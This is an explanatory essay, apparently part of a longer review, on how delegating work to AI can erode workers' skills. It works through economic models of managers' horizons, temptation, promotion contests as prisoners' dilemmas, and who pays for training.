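| | No AI | Chosen with δ = 0.1 | Chosen with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use | 0 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| Output at first | 1 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Output in the long run | 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Skill in the long run | 1 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
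| Years until output falls below 1 | – | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Lifetime value to a worker with δ = 0.1 | 10 | 10.16 | 9.80 |

Suppose first that the worker decides for herself, with a discount rate of 0.1. She gets almost seven years of higher output, followed by output that is at most 1.6% lower than if she had never used AI. With later years counting for less, her total is 10.16, compared with 10 without AI. Caosun and Aral call the lower output at the end a steady-state loss, and she knowingly accepts it because the earlier gains outweigh it.

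Only more patience would change her mind; a warning about deskilling wouldn't, because she has already accounted for it. In this example long-run output is 1 − u², so any AI use eventually lowers output, and someone who cared about the distant future as much as about today would use none.

Caosun and Aral suggest this could happen in entry-level financial analysis with AI drafting, which would include the work of the analyst and her colleague. In data entry, by contrast, they suggest AI could take over completely and still raise output in the long run. Both jobs are only illustrations, since the paper doesn't directly measure α for any job.

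### When a manager makes the choice

Now suppose the manager decides. With δ = 0.5, he values the worker's future output at 2 without AI and about 2.20 with it, so by his own standards he gains from AI. But the worker, who will live with her skills for longer, values the future with AI at 9.80, less than the 10 she would have had without it. AI leaves her worse off over her lifetime than if nobody had adopted it, which Caosun and Aral call the augmentation trap.

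If the manager moves to another job after three years, his record will look good because the worker's output will still be 3% higher than when he introduced AI. Her skill will have fallen to 0.81, but nobody will see this unless she has to work without AI.

A manager can push AI use beyond what the worker would choose without putting her in the trap. In the example, she is worse off than without AI only if his discount rate is above 0.3, or roughly a three-year horizon. Caosun and Aral give another example, with α = 0.8 and β = 1.3, in which a manager with a three-year horizon chooses nearly twice as much AI use as a worker planning ten years ahead (0.26 compared with 0.14). Putting their values into the formulas, with γ = 1, gives the worker a lifetime value of about 10.07 under the manager's choice, slightly more than she would have without AI.

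The trap can also arise with a patient manager if the worker gets value from her skill that the firm ignores, such as the ability to change jobs or to understand her own field. In the first example, this value would need to be at least a sixth of what the skill is worth in output. Even an AI use level of 0.125, which is best for output, would then leave her worse off overall.

Sometimes the worker, rather than the manager, is impatient. Caosun and Aral note that a worker whose promotion depends on this quarter's output may let her skills fade to raise it, even though this hurts both her and the firm in the long run. Shareholders may also have longer horizons than managers.

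The welfare figures need care because the model assumes the worker receives everything she produces. An employee on a fixed salary might get none of the early gain and still have weaker skills when she looks for her next job. But the model also gives no value to the effort she saves, which many workers would consider a large part of the benefit.

Caosun and Aral have not tested whether managers with shorter horizons choose more AI. They classified earlier experiments by how much judgement the work required, and this classification separated the experiments where AI helped weaker workers most from those where it helped stronger workers most. That result supports the distinction between α and β, but it doesn't test what happens to skill over time.

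### How novices and experts can drift apart

If β is above 1, experts gain more from AI than novices do, so they use it more. Their skill then declines, which makes AI less useful to them, and they use it less. People with the same potential all end up at the same skill level.

If β is below 1, novices gain more from AI than experts do. Novices use it heavily and lose practice, which makes AI look even better compared with working alone. Experts use it sparingly, keep practising and need it less and less. When this effect is strong enough, the skill gap between the two groups never closes.

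If an office has S̄ = 5, α = 2.5, β = 0.3, γ = 1 and κ = 0.1, the best choice for a manager who cares only about today's output is u = (2.5 − 0.7S)/2, with u kept between 0 and 1.

A worker with a skill of 1 gets u = 0.9. Her output rises at once from 1 to 1.81, but her skill starts falling towards 0.5, which leads her manager to increase her AI use further. She ends up with no skill and an output of 1.5, all of it from AI. A worker with a skill of 3 gets u = 0.2, so her skill starts rising towards 4. As it rises, the manager reduces her AI use, and she eventually reaches a skill of 5 without using AI. The first worker could have reached 5 too, because she had the same potential.

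The dividing line is a skill of 1.67. A less patient manager has a higher line, so a worker whose skill is just above her own line can be below his. Caosun and Aral prove that this difference in patience can determine whether she reaches her potential or loses her skill entirely.

The illustration of this split uses the same values and the same dividing line, 1.67, with a discount rate of 0.1. But that line applies to someone who ignores the future completely. At a discount rate of 0.1, practising without AI is worth 25 to a complete beginner, and leaving everything to AI is worth 15. An informed decision-maker would therefore not leave all of the beginner's work to AI.

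At a discount rate of 0.5, a beginner is worth about 1.7 with practice and 3 with AI doing everything, while an expert is worth 10 without AI and 5.5 with AI doing everything. A manager this impatient could knowingly accept the loss of the beginner's skill while protecting the expert's, but in this example that takes much more impatience than the paper suggests.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* models workers who respond only to how AI's results compare with their own. These workers also end up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and full delegation. With the model's default settings, a worker who starts out exactly as skilled as the AI reaches full skill if she initially delegates less than a third of her tasks, but eventually delegates everything if she initially delegates more.

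### When better AI lowers output

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) also finds that AI can reduce long-run output, but in its model, workers choose their own effort and think only about the present. A worker's output depends on her effort, her skill and the help she gets from AI. Better AI lets her put in less effort, which makes her less likely to improve.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that low-skilled workers complete 10 reports a month with or without AI, because they use it to reduce their effort. High-skilled workers complete 15 without AI and 20 with it. At a given skill level, then, using AI doesn't lower anyone's output.

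Without AI, the low-skilled workers practise hard, and in the long run two thirds of the workforce is highly skilled and the average is 13.3 reports. With AI, they practise much less, only a sixth of the workforce is highly skilled, and the average falls to 11.7. Aouad and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

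This result requires skills to fade quickly. If they hardly fade, nearly everyone eventually becomes highly skilled even with little effort, and AI raises output. Caosun and Aral find that a higher κ, which speeds up both learning and forgetting, makes a long-run loss less likely. The two findings are compatible because the models differ. When κ is higher, Caosun and Aral's decision-maker sees the damage coming sooner and uses AI less. In the other model, workers don't look ahead, and a faster loss of skill doesn't come with faster learning. Aouad and colleagues report that their paradoxes can also occur when workers do look ahead.

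They also describe how output can fall without any loss of skill. Suppose a finished report needs 1 unit of input, and a worker's skill supplies 0.2. Without AI, she completes the report by supplying the other 0.8 through effort, which lowers her payoff by 0.7 per unit. She then gets an AI system that can supply the 0.8 itself but fails one time in five. She has to decide how hard to work before she knows whether it has failed.

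Extra effort now makes a difference only in the one report out of five where the AI fails. Each unit of effort therefore brings her an average benefit of 0.2, while its burden on her is still 0.7, so she stops trying. Average output falls from 1 to 0.84 because the failed reports contain only what her skill supplies. She is better off because she saves all the effort, but her employer gets less.

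A firm that saw output fall after introducing AI could easily blame deskilling by mistake. Testing staff without AI would help to show whether they have lost skills. If they can still do the work as well as before, the problem is how much effort they put in or how well they check the AI's work.

Aouad and colleagues have another explanation for why the skill gap between novices and experts may widen. In their model, skilled workers are better at noticing when AI has failed, and they put effort into those tasks. Novices can't tell good output from bad, so they may put no effort into either and miss the practice. Some workers in Lee and colleagues' survey also described difficulty judging AI output. If this difficulty is the main cause, a novice could fall behind even when AI is no more useful to her than to an expert.

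### When the easy option is tempting

In Caosun and Aral's model, AI can't harm a worker who chooses for herself and values her future correctly, because she can always choose not to use it. In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, dated August 19, 2026, Drew Fudenberg of MIT and David K. Levine of Royal Holloway and Washington University in St. Louis instead assume that resisting an easy reward takes self-control, and that using self-control makes a person worse off.

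Their worker is a junior researcher choosing between a quick project that pays off now and a long project that pays more later. She can do either herself or hand it to AI, which is more likely to succeed than she is while she is still unskilled. Only doing the work herself lets her become skilled. The payoff from each option is

expected reward − k(T − r)²

where r is the immediate reward she can expect from that option, T is the largest immediate reward she could have had, and k is how hard she finds it to resist. The square means that resisting a temptation twice as large costs four times as much.

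Suppose she succeeds 40% of the time on her own and 80% of the time with AI. Success on a quick project is worth 1, success on a long one is worth 2 after allowing for the delay, and k is 1. Her biggest temptation without AI is the quick project, which has an expected reward of 0.4. When AI is available, the biggest temptation becomes having AI do the quick project, which raises the expected reward to 0.8.

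| Project she does herself | Payoff if AI doesn't exist | Payoff if AI is available but she doesn't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Long | 0.64 | 0.16 |

Before AI, she chose the long project. Once AI is available, she switches to the quick one if she is patient enough to keep working without AI. AI's availability lowers her payoff for the period from 0.64 to 0.24, even though she never uses it. Fudenberg and Levine call this "reversal." She can still become skilled, but she gives up the more valuable project.

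Less patient researchers use the AI and give up the learning. Some hand the long project to the AI, which Fudenberg and Levine call "blowing off." Others would have done the long project themselves but switch to the quick one with AI, which Fudenberg and Levine call "discouragement."

More surprisingly, AI can also encourage people to learn. In the model, a skilled researcher faces bigger temptations because she could succeed at any quick project she liked, so some researchers prefer to stay unskilled. AI tempts unskilled researchers in a similar way, so avoiding skill no longer helps them much, and they may decide to acquire it. They are still worse off than before AI. This happens only if the long project is very valuable.

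The reversal depends on the assumption that the cost of resisting rises with the square of the temptation. If it rose in proportion to the temptation, AI would make both of the researcher's own projects less attractive by the same amount, and she would still prefer the long one. The paper proves what follows from its assumptions about self-control, but doesn't estimate that cost for real workers. The skipped problems in Liu and colleagues' experiments are consistent with temptation, but a lack of practice could also explain them.

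One test for temptation would be to offer workers a setting that blocks their own access to AI for a morning. A worker like the one in Caosun and Aral's model would have no use for it. If many people chose it and did more demanding work as a result, temptation would probably be part of the problem.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Caosun and Aral assume that AI's ability stays fixed, which is hard to defend over a working life. In the worked example with δ = 0.1, the decision-maker doesn't use AI at all if α is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1.25, she uses it and output eventually falls below its starting level. Above 1.25, output stays above that level. If α rose from 1 to 2, she would raise her AI use to about 0.63. Her skill would fall much further, to 0.38, but long-run output would be 1.23.

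An improvement of that size within the first seven years could keep her output from ever falling below 1. But a better AI system also gives people a reason to practise less. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, a more capable AI widens the range of starting points from which a worker ends up with no skill.

*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff and AI that keeps improving. It uses the April version of the model, which Caosun and Aral have since revised. In the main simulation, the firm loses no output until 2032 and only 1.5% by 2035, but by then its capacity for work that AI can't do has fallen by 41%. These dates are too uncertain to plan around, because Catrinescu had to assume how quickly firms adopt AI and describes the speed at which AI absorbs experts' knowledge as the model's least certain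 number.

The assumption that skill falls in proportion to AI use also matters a great deal. If people instead kept all their skill as long as they did at least three quarters of the work themselves, anyone in the worked example could use AI for the other quarter and permanently raise output to about 1.19 without losing any skill.

The available evidence doesn't show that skill loss is simply proportional to AI use, since how people used the assistant seemed to matter in Shen and Tamkin's trial. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) interprets research on programmers and students similarly, noting that wholesale delegation reduced people's understanding while some other ways of using AI preserved it. Measuring only the amount of AI use misses the difference between an hour of asking questions and an hour of pasting answers.

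The learning rate, κ = 0.3, is also an illustration. After the Polish clinics in Budzyń and colleagues' study introduced AI, doctors used it in about 53% of colonoscopies. With u = 0.53, the model predicts that skill would fall by just under 4% in three months. The detection rate without AI actually fell by about 21%. κ would have to be around 2, nearly seven times as high, for lost skill to explain the whole fall, but much of it may well have had other causes.

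The third assumption is that people learn nothing from work they do with AI. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that this rules out AI that teaches, and that workers may gain new skills, such as system design, while losing old ones. If work done with AI instead taught half as much as the same work done without it, the worker in the example would choose to use AI for about 31% of her work. Her skill would settle at 0.84 and her output at 1.06, which is higher than her output before AI.

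For her, the long-run loss disappears once the fraction is above a fifth, and the trap set by the manager with δ = 0.5 disappears once it is above a ninth. Other values would give different thresholds, but these are low enough to make this the most fragile of the three assumptions. Contractor and Reyes's students evidently learned while using AI, but few of them delegated. For people who paste in answers without reading them, a fraction close to zero is quite plausible.

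*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) includes learning from AI in its equation for skill. Workers who stay involved learn partly from AI's good work and partly from taking over when it fails, so their learning is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is how often AI fails. That product is 0.25 when AI fails half the time, 0.09 when it fails one time in ten and about 0.01 when it fails one time in a hundred. In this model, people can learn a good deal alongside a mediocre AI system but very little alongside an excellent one. Even a completely uninvolved worker keeps some skill over the model's two periods, whereas in Caosun and Aral's model that worker's skill eventually falls to zero.

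Research on calculators gives some reason for optimism. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving skills. But pupils with calculators still have to decide what to calculate, a decision that workers can also delegate to AI.

Caosun and Aral propose an experiment that would test their model much more directly. A firm would randomly assign some managers to bonuses based on short-term results and others to bonuses based on several years of results. If the model is right, managers with short-term bonuses should push AI use further, and their staff should lose more skill, but only in jobs where AI's own contribution is modest. The firm would also have to test how well staff work without AI, before the experiment and every six months during it. Even then, the result would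 apply to workers considered individually, because the model leaves out competition between them.

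## When does delegation become a collective-action problem?

Delegation becomes a collective-action problem when workers compete for a fixed number of rewards and delegating improves each worker's chance of winning one by enough to outweigh the loss of skill. They all delegate and lose skill, but no more of them win than before. It is unclear how many offices meet these conditions, because there is little direct evidence on how colleagues affect each other's use of AI.

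### A contest for one promotion

Caosun and Aral's worker has no rivals. Suppose instead that the analyst and a colleague are competing for a promotion worth 20. Each can practise by writing reports by hand, or delegate the reports to AI. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, worth 10 on average. If only one delegates, that person hands in more reports and wins. Anyone who delegates loses future skill worth 6, in the same invented units as the prize.

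| | Colleague practises | Colleague delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst practises | 10 each | Analyst 0, colleague 14 |
| Analyst delegates | Analyst 14, colleague 0 | 4 each |

If her colleague practises, the analyst gets 14 by delegating and 10 by practising. If he delegates, she gets 4 by delegating and 0 by practising. Delegating is better for her whatever he does, and the same is true for him. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which they both delegate and get 4 each, although they would have got 10 each if both had practised.

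More generally, let W be the value of the prize and c the net private cost of delegating. This is the value of the lost skill minus anything else the worker gains from delegating, such as free time. Delegating raises her chance of winning by half, either from 0 to ½ or from ½ to 1, so she delegates if c is less than W/2. When both delegate, each gets W/2 − c instead of W/2, so they are worse off only if c is above zero. The contest is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

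0 < c < W/2

With a prize of 20, the net cost has to be between 0 and 10. The table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

| Version of the contest | Both practise | Both delegate | Only one delegates | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill cost of 6 | 10 each | 4 each | 14 and 0 | Both delegate and are worse off |
| Skill cost of 12 | 10 each | −2 each | 8 and 0 | Both practise |
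| Skill cost of 6, private gain of 8 | 10 each | 12 each | 22 and 0 | Both delegate and are better off |
| Skill cost of 6, lone delegator wins 75% of the time | 10 each | 4 each | 9 and 5 | Both practise |

With a skill cost of 12, a lone delegator still wins the promotion but ends up with 8, less than the 10 she could expect if both practised. With a private gain of 8, the net cost is −2, and both workers are right to delegate. But the dilemma returns if they lose that gain, for example if it is free time that they end up filling with more work, as employees tended to do at the company Ranganathan and Ye studied.

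The last version matters because delegating doesn't guarantee a win. Most trials of AI at work have found gains in output of a quarter or less, which luck or a better-written report could easily offset. If a lone delegator wins with probability p, delegating is worthwhile only when the skill loss c is less than (p − ½)W, where W is the prize. With a prize of 20 and a skill loss of 6, p has to be above 80%. A bigger prize strengthens the incentive to delegate, so if the promotion were worth 30, a 75% chance would be enough.

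The number of rivals matters too. Suppose four analysts compete for one promotion worth 20, and delegators again always beat people who practise. If all four practise, each can expect 5. But the first to delegate gets 14, so others follow. Once three are delegating, each can expect about 0.7. The fourth would expect −1 if she joined them, so she practises and gets 0. This is still a collective-action problem, because all four would have been better off if everyone had practised. But it isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because each analyst's best choice now depends on what the others do.

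In these examples, "worse off" refers only to the workers. In the original contest, the analyst and her colleague lose 12 between them by delegating. If the extra reports are worth 15 to their employer, it could pay each of them another 7, and all three would be better off. If it pays them nothing extra, the employer gains while they lose.

### When the shared loss is checking

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes a prisoner's dilemma between responsible use of AI, which includes checking its work when the stakes require it, and delegation to maximise output. The payoffs follow the standard order for a prisoner's dilemma:

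T > R > P > S

T is what a person gets by delegating while the other is responsible, and S is what the responsible person gets in that case. Each person gets R if both are responsible and P if both delegate. The promotion contest has the same order, T > R > P > S, with payoffs of 14, 10, 4 and 0.

Hila mentions that people may lose the ability to judge AI's work, but is mainly concerned with shared standards of verification. The dilemma probably fits checking better than skill. If the analyst doesn't check her report, any mistake in it may harm a client or colleague. Suppose an unchecked report causes 12 in losses on average, of which she bears only 3. Her share is well below half the prize, which is 10, so she skips the check even though the total loss is above 10. A loss of skill worth 12 would fall mostly on her, so she would practise.

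Hila describes three routes from individual habits to group behaviour. In the first, people don't observe or talk to each other, and the group's behaviour is the sum of what each person does. An office could become careless in its use of AI this way if most of its analysts each found on their own that AI's answers were usually good enough.

In the second, people respond to what colleagues produce and say about AI. Hila argues that silently watching others succeed with AI encourages delegation, while discussing what counts as acceptable use creates obligations that restrain it. But people may not be honest in these discussions. A colleague may deny using AI to save face, which could lead others to hide their own use.

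The third route is for an employer or profession to change the payoffs by requiring people to disclose their AI use, auditing their work or penalising careless delegation.

Two offices with almost identical staff could end up with very different habits of delegation, because small differences in how people respond to each other can have large effects. Hila draws on Thomas Schelling's idea that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must do something before that person joins in. Suppose one of five analysts delegates whatever the others do, a second joins once one person has, and the remaining three join once two, three and four people have. All five end up delegating. But if the second analyst waits for two people instead of one, only the first ever delegates.

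Delegation lock-in, in Hila's account, is a state in which careful users also start delegating because working more slowly puts them at a disadvantage once most people have switched. Hila gives the benefit of delegating when n people do it as

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn

P(n) is the quality of the result, which eventually falls as errors spread and people get worse at spotting them. C is the effort delegating takes, and r is the benefit a worker gets from each additional person who works the same way.

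In an example with invented numbers, an office has ten people, P(n) = 8 − 0.4n, C = 2 and r = 0.1, so delegating is worth 4 − 0.1n. Careful work has a quality of 9 and requires effort of 3.6, so it is worth 2.5 plus 0.1 for each person who works carefully. If everyone is careful, they get 3.5 each. The first person to delegate gets 3.9, and everyone else has a similar reason to switch. Once all ten delegate, they get 3 each. Anyone who returned to careful work alone would get only 2.6, so no one switches back, even though everyone would be better off if they all did.

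Hila doesn't think lock-in is inevitable. It could break down if nobody can tell good work from bad and undetected errors multiply. A lasting minority who care about understanding or accuracy could keep it from becoming complete, or institutions could impose rules that make careful work worthwhile. The paper is theoretical and has no data on which of these is most likely.

Talking is often enough to solve what game theorists call a coordination problem. Hila's example is a small team deciding whether to disclose its AI use, where everyone does best by following the same rule. The analyst and her colleague could also agree to practise, but in the promotion contest each would gain 4 by breaking the agreement. If they faced the same contest repeatedly, breaking it could reduce their payoffs from 10 to 4 in every later round. The agreement could then hold as long as each round counted for at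 least 40% as much as the one before. But a promotion usually ends the contest, and neither of them can easily see whether the other is delegating.

### Tournaments and rat races

Competition for promotion doesn't always discourage skill. Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, model two equally able workers who decide how much skill to acquire before competing. A worker's output is the sum of skill and luck, and whoever produces more gets the larger of two prizes. Workers acquire skill until

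(gap between the prizes) × (extra chance of winning from one more unit of skill) = cost of one more unit of skill

Suppose a unit of skill is worth 6 to the firm and raises a worker's chance of winning by 10 percentage points in an even contest. Reaching a skill level of s costs a worker s²/2, so one more unit costs s. If the gap between the prizes is 60, each worker chooses a skill level of 6. That skill is worth 36 to the firm and costs the worker 18, leaving 18. If the gap is 75, each chooses 7.5, which is worth 45 and costs about 28, leaving about 17. The workers are then acquiring too much skill, and a rival firm could attract them by offering a smaller gap.

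As in the promotion contest, the two workers make the same choice and each wins half the time. But their effort makes them more productive, so it isn't wasted. Lazear and Rosen show that with the right gap between the winner's and loser's pay, a tournament is as efficient as paying workers for each unit they produce, provided that the workers don't mind risk.

This result depends on skill helping people win. If AI does so much of the work that another unit of unaided skill raises the chance of winning by only 2 percentage points, a gap of 60 would lead each worker to choose a skill level of just 1.2. That is a problem if the firm still needs people who can work without AI, but otherwise investing less in skill may be the right response.

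If the analyst were paid per report, her colleague's delegation would not lower her pay. She might still delegate to earn more, but not because he had delegated. Her manager could recreate the rivalry by cutting the rate once most people were producing more reports.

Economists have long argued that competition at work can lead people to do too much. The idea of a rat race goes back to Akerlof's *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (1976). Barlevy and Neal explain in *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* (2017) that long hours in this kind of model sort people with different characteristics into different teams. Nobody gains by cutting back alone, even though the hours are inefficient.

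The best-known evidence comes from law firms. *Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996) points out that partners share their firm's income, so they want to promote associates who will keep working hard. Partners can't observe this willingness directly, so they use billable hours, the time lawyers charge to clients, as an indicator. Associates therefore work too many hours. The paper's data from two large law firms supported this conclusion.

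A more recent survey is consistent with it. Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours* reports that more than half of the "Gen-Z" associates surveyed would give up some salary for fewer billable hours. But associates could feel this way in any demanding job. To detect a rat race, a survey would have to ask whether they would cut their hours if no one else did, and whether they would want to if every associate did.

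Barlevy and Neal offer another explanation for the long hours. A firm needs to find out which associates could become good partners, and it learns more by giving them more tasks. In this model, what the firm learns can justify the heavy workload. This would explain why lawyers who leave the partnership track, and so no longer need to be assessed as potential partners, work much shorter hours, often at higher hourly pay.

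Evidence from law firms supports the claim that competition for promotion can make a group of professionals worse off, but it doesn't show that competition reduces their skills. Long hours, like delegation to AI, can begin with an employer rewarding something it can count. But an associate who spends another evening on contracts probably gets some practice, whereas an analyst who delegates another report gets very little.

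A model by Bengt Holmström, which Barlevy and Neal also describe, may be closer to the analyst's situation. In it, young workers put in extra effort to make employers think they are more able. Employers expect this and adjust for it, so the effort doesn't fool them, but a worker who stopped would look less able than she is. If a manager comes to expect two reports from everyone, the analyst's one report counts against her even if no promotion is available.

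### Why some workers would keep practising

The most obvious objection to calling delegation a collective-action problem is that skill is largely a private asset. A fishing boat that takes too many fish leaves fewer for the others, but when the analyst's colleague stops practising, most of the skill he loses is his own, so he has a good reason to protect it. His delegation harms her by winning him the promotion, but he won't delegate if he values his skill highly enough.

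How much a worker values his skill depends partly on his patience. Suppose losing it would leave him worse off by 2 a year for the next ten years. A patient worker with a discount rate of 0.1 values that loss at about 12.6 today, which is more than half the prize, so he practises. An impatient worker with a rate of 0.5 values it at only about 4, so he delegates.

If the analyst is patient and her colleague isn't, he delegates and wins the promotion. She gets a payoff of 0 from practising, but delegating would have left her with −2.6, so practising is still her better choice. This is not a prisoner's dilemma, but the firm has promoted the person who let his skill decline. If the new job involves checking other people's reports, that may be worse for the firm than a dilemma in which both delegate.

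Employers can also reward competence. A manager who asks analysts to explain their reports, or remembers whose figures turned out to be wrong, lowers a lone delegator's chance of winning. Once that chance is 80% or less, the original dilemma disappears. Firms that promote from within have a strong reason to consider more than the number of reports. Barlevy and Neal assume that a partner without the right ability would do enormous damage, and a junior who delegates everything gives the firm little information about that ability.

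This objection is stronger for a small team that works on the same accounts every day, because colleagues can probably tell who understands the accounts. A distant committee that compares output figures for hundreds of people can't tell, and the skill it overlooks may not matter until years after the promotion.

Finally, some workers may gain by being the only one who can still do the work unaided. Suppose the analyst gets 5 for practising while her colleague delegates, perhaps because clients ask for her when the AI's figures look wrong. She is then better off practising than delegating too, which would get her 4. But if he practises, she still does better by delegating, which gets her 14 instead of 10. One of them will probably delegate while the other practises. Together they get 19, almost as much as the 20 they would get if both practised.

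This resembles Hila's stable mixture of people who delegate and people who check. It is more plausible for an experienced analyst, who already has a skill that others might need, than for a beginner, who would have to practise for years before anyone asked for her. Even for the experienced analyst, the reward depends on clients or managers noticing that she is different.

### Do colleagues' AI habits spread?

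The closest direct evidence comes from Microsoft, where Murphy-Hill and colleagues also studied who started using Copilot CLI, one of the company's AI agents for programmers. They compared engineers with and without colleagues who had used the tool in the previous two weeks.

| Colleagues who had used the tool | Odds of trying it | Odds of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of those under the same manager's manager | +216% | +66% |
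| The engineer's own manager | +82% | +22% |

Engineers' odds of trying the tool were also 54% higher when at least a quarter of the people they regularly exchanged code reviews with had used it. An increase of 216% means the odds were just over three times as high. If an engineer with no such colleagues had a 2% chance of trying the tool in a given week, the chance would rise to about 6%. "Continuing" means using the tool on at least five of the first 14 days.

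These are large differences, and the researchers adjusted for the week, the division and engineers' earlier use of AI. But they acknowledge that they can't separate the influence of colleagues from the tendency of similar engineers to work together. The link was also weaker for people who reviewed each other's code than for the wider group, though we might expect the opposite if engineers were mainly copying what they saw. A senior manager who recommended the tool to everyone below her could produce this pattern without anyone copying a colleague.

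Even if colleagues did influence each other, competition might not be the reason, because engineers could have learned about a useful tool from people they trusted. The psychologist Cat Hicks said in LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026) that enthusiasm and fear of looking foolish produce the same adoption figures in the short term. The Microsoft study measured whether engineers opened the tool, so someone who asked it a single question counted as having tried it. It didn't measure how much engineers delegated or whether their skills changed.

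A randomised trial could separate colleagues' influence on each other from similarity between them, but the available one was poorly suited to this. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant and splits the results by how many of a worker's close colleagues also had access. Even in the half of workers with more such colleagues, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average, and many workers had just one colleague with access. According to the paper, the trial may therefore have been unable to detect effects on teams.

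A better trial would give AI to a few people in some randomly chosen teams and nearly everyone in others. Researchers could then compare the two kinds of team by how much work the people who already had AI delegate to it. To test the effect of the promotion contest, they would also need to vary whether managers rewarded workers for their rank against coworkers or for their own work.

Managers may influence workers' use of AI more than colleagues do. In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026) analysed surveys of more than 30,000 US employees and found that those who thought their employer had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week. Clear instructions may encourage use, but frequent users may also be more likely to know their employer's strategy. Makridis notes that there is limited direct evidence on what determines how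 quickly AI use spreads among colleagues.

Ranganathan and Ye described workers under pressure from their colleagues' output. This is closer to the mechanism in the contest, but those workers may have been responding to a shared sense of what was normal rather than competing for promotion. Cornelia Walther, a visiting scholar at Wharton, argues that firms face a similar collective-action problem as each firm's gains from AI become the standard for the others, but she doesn't test the claim.

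## Who pays for skills that any employer can use?

In theory, workers mostly pay for skills that any employer can use, by accepting lower pay while they learn. A firm pays only if it can keep some of the benefit. AI may weaken both arrangements, because it makes a beginner's work less valuable and hands-on practice more expensive. Among young Americans, employment in jobs exposed to AI has fallen well behind employment in other jobs since late 2022, mainly because firms hired fewer young workers. Economists disagree about how much of the gap is due to AI, and there is far less evidence on training itself.

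The analyst's employer could end the promotion contest by rewarding competence, but it also competes with other firms. If it gives her time to write reports without AI, it pays for the slower work, and another firm may then hire her and benefit from her skills.

### Why a competitive firm might not train its staff

A general skill is worth as much to other employers as to the one where the worker learned it. Reading company accounts is a general skill, but knowing the quirks of one firm's billing system isn't. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker argued that firms in a competitive labour market wouldn't pay for training in general skills.

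Suppose the analyst's work is worth $50,000 a year. A year of close supervision would cost her firm $10,000 and make her work worth $55,000 a year from then on, at any firm. After that, rivals will offer her $55,000 and her employer has to match them, so it gets nothing back for the $10,000 it spent. The training can still happen if she pays for it by accepting $40,000 during the training year. She then earns an extra $5,000 in each later year.

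Real firms sometimes pay for general training. Singh, Ghosh and Dai's *Managing the Human Fallback* cites a 1999 explanation by Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke. When training raises a worker's output, her pay often rises by less, for example because looking for another job takes time or because other employers can't tell how much she has learned. If the analyst's pay rises by 2 when her output rises by 5, her firm keeps 3 a year and recovers the 10 it spent on training in the fourth year, as long as she stays.

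When AI can write the report, letting the analyst write it by hand becomes a form of training, and her firm gives up output to provide it. Becker's solution, accepting lower pay during training, also becomes harder for her. If AI does routine work so cheaply that a beginner's output is worth only 20, her pay in the training year would have to fall from 40 to 10. Few graduates could live on that, and minimum wage law might forbid it. This is an inference from Becker's argument, and it assumes that AI lowers the value of beginners' work instead of helping them produce more.

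Catrinescu estimates that producing one senior professional costs about €433,000, and that the worker pays 93% of it. The estimate is based on assumptions rather than records of what people spent. It uses Dutch salaries and includes tuition, earnings given up while studying, and five hours a week of learning in the worker's own time for twenty years. The listed costs don't include practice during paid hours, so the employer's true share may be larger.

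### How much practice keeps a skill alive?

*Managing the Human Fallback* models a firm whose AI sometimes fails but otherwise outperforms a worker. When the AI fails, the worker has to take over. The firm chooses her engagement, which is how much of the work goes through her instead of being left to AI alone.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| h | Worker engagement, from 0 (none) to 1 (full) | chosen by the firm |
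| π | Probability that AI fails | 0.25 or lower |
| γ | Erosion rate | 0.2 |
| φ | Learning rate | 0.8 |
| α | AI's output when it works | 0.9 |
| s | What the worker can produce without AI | 0.5 |

In each period,

skill lost = γ(1 − h)(1 − π)(α − s)

skill gained = φhπ(1 − π)(α − s)

She loses skill when AI works and she isn't involved. She gains it by staying involved, though she learns little if AI hardly ever fails. Her skill stays the same when the loss equals the gain. Cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves γ(1 − h) = φhπ, so

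h = γ/(γ + φπ)

If AI fails a quarter of the time, h is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2), or 0.5. The next table adds the cost to the firm, assuming that full engagement moves output halfway from AI's level to the worker's.

| How often AI fails | Engagement that preserves skill | Expected output given up |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.50 | 9% |
| 5% | 0.83 | 18% |
| 1% | 0.96 | 21% |

When the AI's failure rate falls from one in four to one in twenty, the firm needs the worker's skill only a fifth as often, but preserving it costs about twice as much. If the firm keeps her engagement at 0.5 after this improvement, her skill falls from 0.50 to 0.47 in one period.

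These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured γ and φ in an office. They also depend on the assumption that people need failures to learn. Singh and colleagues consider other learning rules. Under one of them, people learn just by working alongside AI that functions, and the engagement needed is 0.2 however reliable the AI is. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial seem to have learned a good deal from errors, which favours the original rule, but the errors were mostly their own, not the AI's.

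### Which workers would a firm keep in practice?

If workers can't leave, the firm in the model picks a target skill level and engages each worker just enough to reach it. Suppose the target is 0.5 and AI fails a quarter of the time.

| Skill now | Next period with no engagement | Next period with full engagement | What the firm chooses | Resulting skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.325 | 0.475 | Full engagement | 0.475 |
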